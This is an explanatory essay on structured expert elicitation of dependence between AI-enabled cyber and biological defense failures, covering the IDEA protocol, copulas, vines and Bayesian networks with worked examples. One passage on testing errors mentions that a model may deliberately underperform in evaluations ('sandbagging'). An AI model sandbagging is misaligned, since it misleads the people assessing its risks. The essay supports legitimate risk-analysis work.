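# Eliciting the Dependence Between AI Threats and Defense Failures from Experts

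## What dependence means here and why experts are asked for it

Expert elicitation is the practice of asking specialists for numbers. Structured expert judgment is a fixed procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them. Analysts use expert elicitation when data are absent or uninformative and someone still has to make a critical decision (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2022, *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*). Most elicited numbers concern a single quantity, such as a failure rate or a cost. Asking how two uncertain quantities depend on each other is harder. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises that question because it may help attackers in several fields during the same few years, and the defenses in those fields may then fail together.

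In a made-up example, event A is that defenses against AI-enabled cyberattack fail badly in the next five years, with probability 0.10. Event B is that defenses against AI-assisted biological attack fail badly in the same period, with probability 0.05. These are marginal probabilities, meaning each is the probability of one event taken alone.

The marginals alone do not determine the joint probability, which is the probability that both events happen. If A and B are independent, the joint probability is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one in 200. If B happens only when A does, it is 0.05, or one in 20. This is the maximum, because A and B cannot happen together more often than B happens. The joint probability could also be below 0.005, and would be zero if one failure ruled out the other. So two analysts can agree on both marginals and still differ tenfold on the chance that both failures happen.

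A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If the joint probability is 0.005, P(B given A) is 0.05, the same as the marginal probability of B. A and B are then independent, because learning that A happened doesn't change the probability of B. Any other value of P(B given A) means they are dependent. If the joint probability is 0.05, for example, P(B given A) rises to 0.50. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which an expert thinks a bad cyber failure would raise the probability of a bad biological one from 0.05 to 0.20.

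| | Independent | In between | Strongest dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A and B) | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| P(B given A) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| P(A given B) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Correlation of A and B | 0 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| P(at least one of them) | 0.145 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Correlation measures how strongly two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For two yes-or-no events, it is the joint probability minus the product of their individual probabilities, divided by √[P(A)(1 − P(A))P(B)(1 − P(B))]. This divisor is about 0.065 here. The highest correlation in the table is 0.69 because A is twice as likely as B, so A must sometimes happen alone. For quantities, such as money lost and people infected, analysts often use a rank correlation, which measures how closely the two rise and fall together in rank order.

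Dependence makes it less likely that anything goes wrong (bottom row), because the failures tend to happen together. The expected number of failures is 0.15 in every column. Dependence is therefore worse only to the extent that two failures together do more harm than two that happen apart. That seems plausible here, since an epidemic is harder to manage while hospital networks are down, but it is a separate judgment about harm.

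Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles (2018) stress in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* that dependence in this setting is a property of a person's beliefs about the events. One expert can therefore consider two events independent while another, who knows different things, does not. Suppose A and B are linked only because a sudden jump in AI ability would make both more likely. An expert who already knows whether the jump has happened learns nothing about B from hearing that A occurred, but an expert who doesn't know learns a good deal, because A is a sign that the jump has happened.

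### Threats, failures and the links between them

That jump in ability is a common driver, an underlying condition that makes several threats or failures more likely at once. Common drivers can act on the attackers, the defenses, or both. An expert needs to know which link the question is about.

Threats can depend on each other. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, describes this dependence within a single attack. The attacker's skill affects many steps, so the steps do not succeed or fail independently. The same reasoning applies across fields of attack. If one model can write working malicious code and give competent laboratory advice, its release raises both the cyber threat and the biological threat.

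Defense failures can be dependent even when the attackers are unconnected, for example because of errors in testing. Testers may put too little effort into drawing out what a model can do, or the model may deliberately underperform ("sandbagging"). Either way, every risk model built on those tests underestimates the risk. Murray and colleagues single out such errors and expect their probability to outweigh any other parameter. If developers had used the same tests to set safeguards in both fields, those safeguards would therefore be too weak at the same time.

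The link between a threat and a defense failure is especially troublesome because ignoring it can distort even a single marginal. Suppose there is an even chance of a large AI advance in hacking within the five years. With the advance, a serious attack has probability 0.25 and defenses fail against it with probability 0.75. Without it, the figures are 0.05 and 0.25. The chance of a bad failure is then 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.10, the marginal of A. An analyst who first averages each factor, getting 0.15 for the attack and 0.50 for the failure, and then multiplies them gets 0.075, which understates the risk by a quarter. Incentives add to the dependence, because more people attempt an attack that is likely to work. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this effect but leave it out of their calculations for computational reasons. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The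 Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between event probabilities.

### Why there is no record to estimate from

A and B are unprecedented, so one cannot estimate their dependence by counting how often they have occurred together. The lack of data is a bigger problem for estimating dependence than for estimating the probability of a single event. If conditions stayed fixed for fifty years, or ten five-year periods, the chance of seeing no double failure would be about 95% under independence and still about 60% under the strongest dependence. Seeing none would therefore barely help distinguish the two hypotheses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on that risk, but a bound on how often B happens gives almost no information about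 whether it would occur with A.

Conditions also change. Murray and colleagues judged AI incident reports too scarce for robust statistics and not necessarily informative about newer models. Controlled studies of how much a model helps people with a task, and exercises in which experts try to provoke harmful behavior, give richer evidence, but only about the model tested, and it soon goes out of date. Counts of real cyberattacks are hard to interpret because AI ability and attack numbers are both changing, so it is hard to attribute a change in attacks to a particular level of AI ability.

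A correlation measured before the first disaster may also not hold afterward, because attackers and defenders adapt. After a bad cyber failure, governments might strengthen biological defenses too, making B less likely, or they might move staff and money out of biosecurity to deal with the emergency, making B more likely. Attackers who meet a strong defense in one field can switch to another.

Other fields have also turned to experts when data were scarce. When US nuclear analysts produced the Reactor Safety Study in 1975, they had hardly any record of severe accidents at commercial power plants, so they used expert opinion in what Werner and colleagues call a semi-formal way. Many people were very sceptical of the study at the time, but its results looked prescient after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, particularly its inclusion of human error. Later nuclear studies questioned experts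 more formally and in a way that was easier to trace.

### How a structured elicitation runs

The best-known formal procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, first developed for military forecasting. The organisers put the same questions several times to a selected group of anonymous experts, show them each other's answers between rounds, and look for a consensus (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023, *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*). In one study, for example, the experts received the mean answers, a measure of their spread, a summary of the written comments, and their own previous response (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024, *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*).

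Experts in a pure Delphi never talk to one another, so a misread question can go uncorrected through every round. Modified versions put a discussion between two rounds of rating. According to i2Insights' *Generating evidence using the Delphi method* (2023), though, participants in one well-known variant lose their anonymity, and the panel can have no more than 18 members if the discussion is to be worthwhile.

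The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi method that grew out of Australian work on biosecurity. Murray and colleagues chose it for their estimates of AI-enabled cyber risk. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, sets out the steps, which would run roughly as follows for event B.

1. **Choosing experts.** The team recruits about 10 to 20 people, as varied as possible in background and specialty. The main test is whether a person can understand the question. Age, publications and reputation are poor guides to who will judge well.
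2. **Training.** At an opening meeting the team explains the procedure and goes through the wording. "Fail badly" would not pass. It needs a threshold, a place and an end date. Experts then try practice questions that will soon have answers, such as weather forecasts or stock prices.
3. **Individual estimates.** Each expert works alone and gives the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best guess. The order matters, since people who begin with a best guess tend to stay close to it. For quantities there is a fourth question: how sure the expert is that the truth lies inside the range.
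4. **Discussion.** Everyone sees a chart of all the answers under code names. A facilitator asks what could make the true value higher or lower, and clears up differences over what the words mean. Agreement is not the goal, and here IDEA departs from the classic Delphi.
5. **Second estimates.** Each expert answers again, in private.
6. **Aggregation.** The analyst combines the second answers, usually by a simple average. Other protocols give more weight to experts who did well on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know.

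In one case from the guide, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on an Australian reef. One member's estimate was far higher than the rest, and the group average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the measured value of 0.14.

That question was one of 14 about the Great Barrier Reef that Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) put to 76 people in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. Of the 58 people who stayed for the second round, 44 changed a best guess, and 36 of those became more accurate overall. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second, so their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual outcomes, moved close to its target. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise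 predicted accuracy, and pooling all 58 people did no better than a typical group of five to nine. This is decent evidence for asking several people twice, but weaker evidence for the discussion between rounds, because no comparison group revised its answers without one. Every question also concerned a single quantity on a closely monitored reef, with an answer due within months.

### What changes when the question is about dependence

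The steps stay the same, but several become harder, and the marginals have to be agreed earlier, before experts say anything about dependence. Werner and colleagues explain that otherwise each expert conditions on a private guess, and nobody can sensibly combine the answers. Suppose two experts both put P(B given A) at 0.20, but one privately thinks B has probability 0.05 and the other 0.20. The first expert's answer then means that A quadruples the probability of B, while the second's means that A and B are independent.

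The analyst then has to choose how to ask the question. Experts can give a conditional probability, a joint probability, a correlation, or a phrase on a scale from "strongly negative" to "strongly positive". Many studies have examined how the form of a question affects answers about single quantities, but Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, found that the evidence for questions about dependence was thin and often conflicting. Some answers about dependence are also impossible once the marginals are fixed (in the example, P(B given A) cannot exceed 0.50), a problem that hardly arises with a single probability.

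Training also has to cover misreadings of joint and conditional probabilities. Some people hear "the probability of A and B" as "A, and then B" and give the conditional probability instead of the joint one. In the middle column of the table, this mistake turns 0.02 into 0.20, an error as large as the gap between independence and the strongest dependence. Others confuse P(B given A) with P(A given B), or assume that "given" means "caused by".

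The 2018 chapter recommends that experts lay out their reasons before they give any numbers, often as a diagram of what influences what. For A and B, that might mean listing the AI advances, budget cuts and testing errors that would affect both fields. A confident member can dictate what goes into a shared diagram, so if that is a concern, each expert should first draw one alone.

Suitable experts are also harder to find. Murray and colleagues note that few experts know both AI and a given field of risk, and that biology may have fewer of them than cybersecurity. Estimating P(B given A) requires some knowledge of all three subjects. The number of questions also grows quickly. Ten threats have ten marginals but 45 pairs, and the IDEA guide advises no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work.

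Averaging experts' answers can even create dependence that none of them believes in. Suppose two experts both believe A and B are independent. One gives them probabilities of 0.18 and 0.09, the other 0.02 and 0.01. Their average marginals are exactly 0.10 and 0.05, but their average joint probability is 0.0082, well above the 0.005 that independence implies. Werner and colleagues consider this tolerable as long as the experts' reasons for independence are recorded separately. Settling the marginals first removes this dependence in a case like this one. If both experts start from 0.10 and 0.05 and believe in independence, both give a joint probability of 0.005, so the average is also 0.005.

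## How copulas turn expert answers into a joint probability

Once the experts have agreed on marginals of 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B, one more number is enough to fix the joint probability. Probability theory limits that number before anyone has thought about hackers or viruses:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

The joint probability of A and B can be anywhere from 0 to 0.05. The lower limit is above zero only when the two events' probabilities add up to more than 1. For example, two events with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6 must happen together at least 30% of the time.

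Because of these limits, P(B given A) cannot exceed 0.50, while P(A given B) can reach 1. Both conditional probabilities come from the same joint probability, so with these marginals P(A given B) is always twice P(B given A), however strongly A and B are linked. If P(B given A) is 0.3, the joint probability is 0.03, and P(A given B) must be 0.03/0.05 = 0.6. Experts who answer 0.3 to both questions contradict themselves, since one answer implies a joint probability of 0.03 and the other 0.015. Asking both questions is therefore a quick check of consistency. If the answers conflict, the analyst can show the expert both joint probabilities and ask which one is meant, instead of averaging them and hiding the mistake.

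The correlation between the two yes-or-no events, A and B, is also limited and can only range from −0.08 to 0.69. A joint probability of 0.03 gives a correlation of 0.38. An expert who considers this "weak to moderate" is wrongly judging it against a maximum of 1.

### Separating the marginals from the dependence

For the correlation to be able to span its full range, the analyst has to measure how severe the failures are, instead of only whether they happen. Let X be the total damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks over the five years, and Y the total damage from AI-assisted biological attacks over the same period. A then means that X falls in the worst 10% of its distribution, and B means that Y falls in the worst 5% of its distribution.

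A copula is a function that joins separate marginal distributions into one joint distribution. It works on percentiles. Write F(x) for the probability that X is at most x, and G(y) for the same with Y. By a theorem that the mathematician Abe Sklar published in 1959, every joint distribution has the form

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

where C is a copula. The theorem also works in reverse, so any copula combined with any marginals gives a legitimate joint distribution. This is what lets analysts elicit the marginals first and the dependence afterward, with no risk that the dependence answer will disturb the marginals. For the worked example only one value of the copula matters:

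P(A and B) = 1 − 0.90 − 0.95 + C(0.90, 0.95) = C(0.90, 0.95) − 0.85

Under independence, C(0.90, 0.95) is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, which gives a joint probability of 0.005. Every copula has a value between 0.85 and 0.90 at that point, so the joint probability must lie between 0 and 0.05.

The Gaussian copula is the usual default. Oakley (2021), in *Eliciting Dependent Distributions using Multivariate Normal Copulas*, explains it as a recipe for simulation:

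1. Draw two numbers from a standard bell curve, with correlation r between them.
2. Convert each number to its percentile.
3. Read off the value at that percentile in each quantity's own marginal distribution.

The correlation r is called "latent" because it describes the hidden bell-curve variables, not the damages or the events themselves. For P(B given A) to equal 0.3, r must be about 0.72. In the intermediate case, where P(B given A) is 0.20, r is about 0.51, while the correlation between the yes-or-no events is 0.23.

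So "the correlation" has no meaning until someone names its type. Besides the two types already mentioned, two rank correlations are common. Spearman's is the ordinary correlation between the percentiles of X and Y. Kendall's is the probability that two randomly chosen cases have the same order on X as on Y, minus the probability that they have opposite orders. Suppose an expert says the correlation is 0.5. If that is a yes-or-no correlation, P(B given A) is 0.38. If it is Kendall's, P(B given A) is 0.29 under a Gaussian copula. If it is Spearman's or the latent r, P(B given A) is about 0.2. The chance that both defenses fail therefore varies by a factor of nearly two, depending on which type the expert meant.

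### The questions and their conversions

Most experts have never thought about a latent correlation, so the analyst asks a different question and converts the answer into one. The table lists the main question formats, reworded here for X and Y, from the 2017 review by Werner and colleagues and from a table in Werner's *Structured Expert Judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling of uncertainty* (2018). The last column gives the answer that corresponds to a latent r of 0.59.

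| Format | Question | Conversion for a Gaussian copula | Answer if r = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct correlation | What is the rank correlation (Spearman's) between X and Y? | r = 2 sin(π × answer / 6) | 0.57 |
| Conditional exceedance | Suppose X turns out above its median. How likely is Y to be above its median too? | r = sin(π(answer − 1/2)) | 0.70 |
| Quadrant probability | How likely are X and Y to fall on the same side of their medians, both above or both below? | the same | 0.70 |
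| Concordance probability | Take two cases at random. How likely is the one with the larger X to have the larger Y as well? | the same | 0.70 |
| Joint probability | How likely are X and Y both to be above their medians? | double the answer, then the same | 0.35 |
| Expected percentile | Suppose X turns out at its 90th percentile. At what percentile do you expect Y? | rank correlation ≈ (answer − 0.5) / 0.4 | 0.73 |

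Several rows use the median formula P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where P is the expert's probability that both quantities will fall on the same side of their medians. An answer of 0.5 means independence, and an answer of 0.7 gives r = sin(0.2π), or about 0.59. In Oakley's example, an expert is uncertain what share of patients will drop out of a clinical trial at each of two centers. She gives a probability of 0.8 that both shares will fall on the same side of her medians, so r is about 0.81. In 1,000 simulated trials, both shares fell on the same side 79.4% of the time.

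The quadrant and conditional-exceedance questions have the same answer as each other under every copula, because each median splits its distribution in half. The concordance answer matches them under the Gaussian copula but need not under others. Oakley uses the name "concordance probability" for what the table calls the quadrant probability, a mix-up that is harmless under the Gaussian copula but can cause errors under others. Concordance proper also requires a population to draw from, so the question suits people's heights and weights better than the next five years of AI-enabled attacks, which will happen only once.

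Small changes in wording can change the probability. With r at 0.59, the chance that Y is above its 95th percentile is 0.30 if X is *above* its own 95th percentile but 0.20 if X is *at* it, because "above" includes cases where X is far higher.

Some analysts avoid numbers and use a verbal scale. In one version that Werner and colleagues describe, the expert picks a point from 1 (very strong negative relationship) to 7 (very strong positive), and the analyst subtracts 4 and divides by 3 to get a rank correlation. Nuclear engineers have long used another scale for human error, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which turns words straight into a conditional probability:

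P(B given A) = (1 + K × P(B)) / (K + 1)

K is 19 for low dependence, 6 for medium, 1 for high and 0 for complete. In the worked example, "low" gives about 0.10, "medium" 0.19 and "high" 0.525. The last figure is impossible, since P(B given A) cannot exceed 0.50 here. The formula allows it because it never uses P(A). The engineers designed the formula for dependence between human errors, and anyone using it for threats in different fields would have to check each result against the limits.

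Experiments are needed to show which question format people answer most accurately. In theory, the quadrant probability is appealing because it stays the same whether the expert thinks in dollars or in orders of magnitude, and Werner and colleagues think it deserves more use. But all the median questions share a weakness, because a bad defense failure is far from the median.

### Why the copula family matters

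Suppose an expert gives 0.7 to the median question. The analyst still has to choose a family of copulas, and many families fit that answer. The Gumbel copula is popular in insurance. Its formula is

C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ))

where θ = 1 means independence and larger values mean stronger dependence. With θ at about 1.68 it has the same rank correlation, 0.57, as a Gaussian copula with r = 0.59. The next table gives the chance that Y is in its worst cases when X is in its worst cases, for three copulas.

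| Worst cases | Independent | Gaussian | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Worst 10% | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Worst 5% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Worst 1% | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Worst 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The Gaussian and Gumbel copulas agree at the median but differ in the upper tail. As the threshold rises, the conditional probability under the Gaussian copula falls slowly toward zero, while under the Gumbel copula it levels off at 2 − 2^(1/θ), or about 0.49. This limit is the standard measure of tail dependence, the tendency of extreme values of two quantities to occur together. A Gaussian copula has no tail dependence unless r is exactly 1.

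In the worked example, an answer of 0.7 at the medians makes P(A and B) about 0.023 under the Gaussian copula and 0.034 under the Gumbel. Without a copula family, the answer does not narrow the joint probability, which could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.05, because A and B occupy such a small corner of the distribution. Both estimates therefore depend on the analyst's choice of family.

Werner and colleagues cite the wide use of the Gaussian copula in financial modeling before the 2008 crash as an example of poor practice. They also found that in many published studies, experts supply the copula's parameters but nobody justifies the choice of copula family. They argue that the field can hardly criticize what the banks did unless it improves this practice.

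The obvious remedy, which can work, is to ask about the tail as well as the middle. Aspinall (2013), in *Expert Elicitation Research Topics*, describes using two exceedance answers to choose among the Gaussian and Frank copulas, which have no tail dependence, and the Gumbel and reverse Clayton copulas, which do. In the table, an expert who gives 0.7 at the median and about 0.3 for the worst 5% fits the Gaussian column, and one who gives 0.7 and 0.5 fits the Gumbel column. This method requires the expert to tell 0.3 from 0.5 for a pair of events that nobody has seen.

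For A and B, the analyst can also skip the median and ask for P(B given A) directly. An answer of 0.3 gives a joint probability of 0.03 under any copula family. The choice of family then matters only for more extreme outcomes. If both copulas are fitted to this 0.3, the chance that Y is in its worst 1% when X is in its worst 1% is about 0.28 under the Gaussian and 0.42 under the Gumbel.

### Asking about the tail through its causes

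"How likely is a biological disaster, given a cyber disaster?" is a hard question to answer in one step. Arbenz and Canestraro, in *Estimating Copulas for Insurance from Scarce Observations, Expert Opinion and Prior Information*, break it into pieces. The expert lists everything that could make X extremely large, including causes that have never occurred. Next come weights, adding up to 1, for how likely each cause is to be the one responsible if X does turn out extremely large. For each cause the expert then estimates the chance that Y is extremely large as well. The analyst multiplies and adds:

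P(Y extreme given X extreme) ≈ sum over causes of P(cause given X extreme) × P(Y extreme given cause)

Here is how that might go for A and B, with made-up figures.

| Cause of a bad cyber failure | Weight | Chance of B given the cause | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump in AI ability that neither field prepared for | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| The same flawed safety tests in both fields | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
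| Something peculiar to cybersecurity | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.20 |

The total is the intermediate case, with a joint probability of 0.02. The expert never has to estimate the probability of the jump, which Arbenz and Canestraro count as an advantage. But the marginals limit that probability. If the jump accounts for 40% of bad cyber failures, its probability is at least 0.04. If B has a 35% chance of happening when the jump occurs, the jump's probability is at most 0.05/0.35, or about 0.14, because otherwise the jump alone would push the probability of B above 0.05. An expert who thinks the jump has a 50% chance of happening has to revise that estimate or one of the others.

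The sum is exact only if, once the cause is known, learning that X was extreme would not change the expert's estimate of Y. This assumption seems wrong for a jump in AI ability, since a jump big enough to break cyber defenses is probably bigger than average. In such cases the method's estimate will be too low unless the expert pictures the severe version of each cause.

Arbenz and Canestraro tried this method with four actuaries who knew industrial fire insurance. X was the monthly loss to buildings and Y the monthly loss to tenants. They agreed on five causes with the actuaries: one very large accidental fire, an unusual number of small fires, arson, terrorism, and riots. The actuaries' totals were 0.40, 0.435, 0.555 and 0.74. Much of the spread came from the single large fire. One actuary gave it a weight of 70% and a 95% chance of also hitting tenants, while another gave 30% and 60%. The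 breakdown therefore also shows where the experts disagree, which a correlation alone would not. According to Werner and colleagues, the actuaries found the questions easy.

The two researchers then used a Gumbel copula to combine these answers with 132 months of Danish fire losses and a prior estimate of 0.2 adapted from an American study. Their combined estimate of tail dependence was 0.335, with a 90% range of 0.24 to 0.43, which is lower than all four experts' estimates. Perhaps the actuaries overestimated, or perhaps eleven years was too short to include the worst months. The data cannot settle which explanation is right, and because the Gumbel copula has only one parameter, ordinary months influence the estimate for extreme ones. AI-enabled disasters would have no comparable loss record, so the estimate would rest on the experts and the prior.

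Werner's thesis has a related technique for preparing experts to answer tail questions. The expert starts from an extreme outcome for one quantity, reasons backward to events that could trigger it, some of them partly visible today, and then reasons forward from those triggers to the other quantity. When Werner tried this on risks to British universities, one expert first called a "perfect storm" extremely unlikely, then realized while talking through the triggers that the question already assumed half of it, and raised the estimate. This is one anecdote, but the same mistake is very easy to make with A and B.

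### Building the joint distribution piece by piece

A parametric family such as the Gumbel fills in the whole distribution from one or two answers. Werner, Bedford and Quigley (2018), in *Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment*, do without a family. They treat the copula as a square, with the percentile of X along one side and that of Y along the other, and cut it into smaller and smaller rectangles. The questions run in this order:

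1. If X is above its median, how likely is Y to be above its median?
2. If X is above its 95th percentile, how likely is Y to be above its median?
3. If Y is above its 95th percentile, how likely is X to be above its median?
4. If X is above its 95th percentile, how likely is Y to be above its own 95th percentile?

The analyst can go on to the 99th percentile or stop at any point. No question has more than one condition. Before each question, a small linear program finds the largest and smallest answers that the constraints still allow.

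Suppose an expert in the worked example answers the median question with 0.7, then says that Y is above its median with probability 0.9 if A happens, and that X is above its median with probability 0.8 if B happens. The last answer means that B and an above-median X occur together with probability 0.04. X is above its median whenever A happens, so A and B occur together with probability at most 0.04. This lowers the ceiling on P(B given A) from 0.50 to 0.40, and the analyst tells the expert about the new ceiling before asking for that probability.

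Of all the copulas that fit the expert's answers, the method chooses the minimally informative one, which is the closest to independence. Closeness is measured by relative information, the average of the logarithm of the copula's density, which is zero under independence. The chosen copula spreads the probability evenly within each rectangle. Earlier work applied the same principle to other inputs, such as a rank correlation or the expected value of an observable quantity, such as a function of the failure times of two machine parts.

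The minimally informative copula is cautious in one sense, because it adds no link that the expert did not mention, but this can make the joint probability of disasters too low. If the expert's only answer is 0.7 at the medians, the copula's density is 1.4 in the two quadrants where X and Y agree and 0.6 in the other two. P(A and B) is then 1.4 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.007, close to the 0.005 under independence. The same answer gave 0.023 under the Gaussian copula and 0.034 under the Gumbel. The method's quality therefore depends on the questions about the corner where A and B both occur, and an analyst who stops before asking them has in effect assumed that the disasters are almost unrelated.

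Werner, Bedford and Quigley tried the method on terrorism insurance. Sixteen experts from insurers, catastrophe modelers and related firms gave marginal distributions for the number of attacks in Central Asia and in Western Europe during 2017. One expert then answered six questions about dependence. The published answers are inconsistent. Given more than 199 attacks in Central Asia, the probability of more than 197 in Western Europe was 0.025 and the probability of more than 225 was 0.04. The second probability cannot be larger, because any count above 225 is also above 197.

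The expert's answers also fail the inverse-probability check. Central Asia's 199 was its 95th percentile and Western Europe's 225 was its 99th, so the 0.04 implies a joint probability of 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. When asked for the reverse conditional probability, the expert said 0.01, which implies 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for the same pair of events, a twentieth as much. These numbers may be misprints, or they may be real answers that the feasible ranges should have excluded. Either way, the example does not show that the safeguard works with a real expert.

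### More than two threats

With three or more quantities, an expert's answers can be consistent for each pair but impossible together. Oakley adds a third quantity to the trial example. The expert gives quadrant probabilities of 0.8 for the first and second quantities, 0.7 for the first and third, and 0.1 for the second and third. The first tends to move with each of the others, but the second and third nearly always move in opposite directions. No Gaussian copula fits all three answers, because the correlation matrix they imply is not positive definite. This means that some weighted sum of the quantities would have a negative variance.

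For three quantities the allowed range has a simple form. Given the latent correlations r12 and r13, the third must lie within

r12 × r13 ± √[(1 − r12²)(1 − r13²)]

In Oakley's case, r12 is 0.81 and r13 is 0.59, so r23 must be between 0 and 0.95. This corresponds to a quadrant probability between 0.5 and 0.9, and the expert's answer of 0.1 is outside that range. The same rule applies to threats. If cyber damage has a correlation of 0.8 with both biological damage and financial fraud, then biological damage and fraud must have a correlation of at least 0.28.

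There are several ways to get a valid matrix. For three quantities, Oakley's software reports how far any one of the three answers would have to move if the other two stayed fixed, and the expert decides which to change. Oakley advises against using this method for more than three. For larger matrices, an algorithm can change many entries slightly until the matrix is valid, but the result may no longer match what the expert believes, and Werner and colleagues stress that the expert has to accept it. The analyst can also tell the expert the allowed range before each question, but this makes the questions harder to think about. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Prior knowledge elicitation* that many elicitation tools can't help with this because they handle only one quantity at a time.

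The amount of work also grows faster than the number of threats, because d quantities form d(d − 1)/2 pairs. Doubling the threats from ten to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Even a full set of pairwise probabilities generally doesn't determine the probability that three or more events happen together. If three defense failures each have probability 0.10, and each pair has probability 0.02 of occurring together, the probability of all three could be anything from 0 to 0.02. A Gaussian copula will produce a figure in that range that the experts did not supply.

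Vines are a way around the consistency problem. A vine builds a copula for many quantities out of two-quantity copulas, some of them conditional on other quantities. According to the lecture slides *Vine copulas and their applications to financial data*, Joe gave the first example in 1996, and Bedford and Cooke introduced a graphical structure for organizing them in 2002. For three quantities the analyst elicits r12 and r13 as before. In place of r23 the expert then judges how the second and third are related *once the first is known*. Call that conditional correlation s. The missing entry is

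r23 = r12 × r13 + s × √[(1 − r12²)(1 − r13²)]

Any s between −1 and 1 puts r23 inside the allowed range, so the expert cannot give an incoherent answer. The same holds for any number of quantities, which is why Aspinall describes vines as collecting constraints that experts can set without restricting the values of the others.

But a vine requires harder questions. A vine for ten threats still has 45 links. Nine are ordinary pairs, eight are conditional on one other threat, seven on two, and so on. The last is conditional on eight, which is too many for anyone to picture. Experts in the studies that Werner and colleagues reviewed grew more worried as the list of conditions got longer. Few experts will give a conditional correlation directly, so the analyst usually asks for probabilities instead, which brings the limits back.

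Suppose an expert says that cyber damage will be above its median with probability 0.7 if the growth in AI ability is above its median. The expert then gives the probability of above-median damage if cuts to security staff are above their median too. If AI growth and staff cuts are independent, this second probability must lie between 0.4 and 1. An answer of 0.7 would mean that the cuts make no difference.

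The analyst can save most of the work by assuming that the higher-order links are zero. If a single driver, such as the growth in AI ability, explains everything that ten threats have in common, ten correlations with the driver replace the 45 pairs. The latent correlation between two threats is then the product of their correlations with the driver. For A and B to have a latent correlation of 0.51, as in the intermediate case, cyber and biological damage would each need a correlation of about 0.72 with the driver. For P(B given A) to be 0.3, each would need about 0.85. An expert who finds these high correlations implausible has a reason either to lower P(B given A) or to name a second driver.

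## How Bayesian networks replace correlations with questions about causes

Experts also begin a Bayesian network by naming the driver. The network is a diagram of causes and effects with a conditional probability distribution at each node. Each node stands for an uncertain event or quantity, and arrows run from causes to effects. A node's causes are called its "parents". Experts say what would make each disaster more likely, and the dependence between the disasters follows from their answers by the laws of probability.

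In the worked example, let D be the event that highly capable AI without working safeguards is widely available during the five years, with probability 0.2. One arrow runs from D to A and another from D to B. The expert gives four more numbers:

| | If D happens | If D does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.4 | 0.025 |
| Probability of B | 0.2 | 0.0125 |

Each row is a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of an effect for every combination of its parents' states. The marginals are still P(A) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.10 and P(B) = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.05.

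Leaving out an arrow between A and B means that they are conditionally independent given D. Once an expert knows whether D has happened, news about A says nothing further about B. The joint probability is therefore a product within each case:

P(A and B) = 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.025 × 0.0125 = 0.01625

This makes P(B given A) about 0.16, more than three times the marginal probability of B. A bad cyber failure raises the probability of D from 0.2 to 0.8, and D makes B more likely.

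The amount by which the joint probability exceeds independence has a simple form:

P(D) × (1 − P(D)) × (0.4 − 0.025) × (0.2 − 0.0125) = 0.01125

A driver therefore creates much dependence only if it strongly affects both events and is itself uncertain. If everyone is sure that AI will improve, the improvement raises the marginal probabilities of A and B but does not make them dependent.

As with correlations, a single driver saves work. If it is the only link between ten threats, experts need to give 21 numbers instead of the 2,047 in a full joint distribution.

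### When the network and the expert disagree

Suppose the same expert says directly that P(B given A) is 0.3. The joint probability is then 0.03, nearly twice the network's figure. No change to the four numbers in the table can produce this result. Since B has probability 0.05 and D has probability 0.2, P(B given D) can be at most 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. Without another link, A is evidence for B only through D, so P(B given A) cannot exceed 0.25 either. The expert has to lower P(D) to about 0.17 or less, add a second shared cause, draw an arrow between A and B, or abandon the estimate of 0.3.

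So the analyst next asks, "If you already knew that such AI was widely available, would a bad cyber failure still change your probability of a bad biological one?" If the expert says no, 0.3 was too high. If the expert says yes, the analyst asks why.

The expert may say that an outbreak is harder to contain while hospital networks are down, which means adding an arrow from A to B. To reach 0.3 while keeping the marginals and the probabilities without D fixed, P(B) given D must be 0.37 if A happens and 0.085 if it doesn't. The expert can then consider whether a cyber failure makes a biological one four times as likely.

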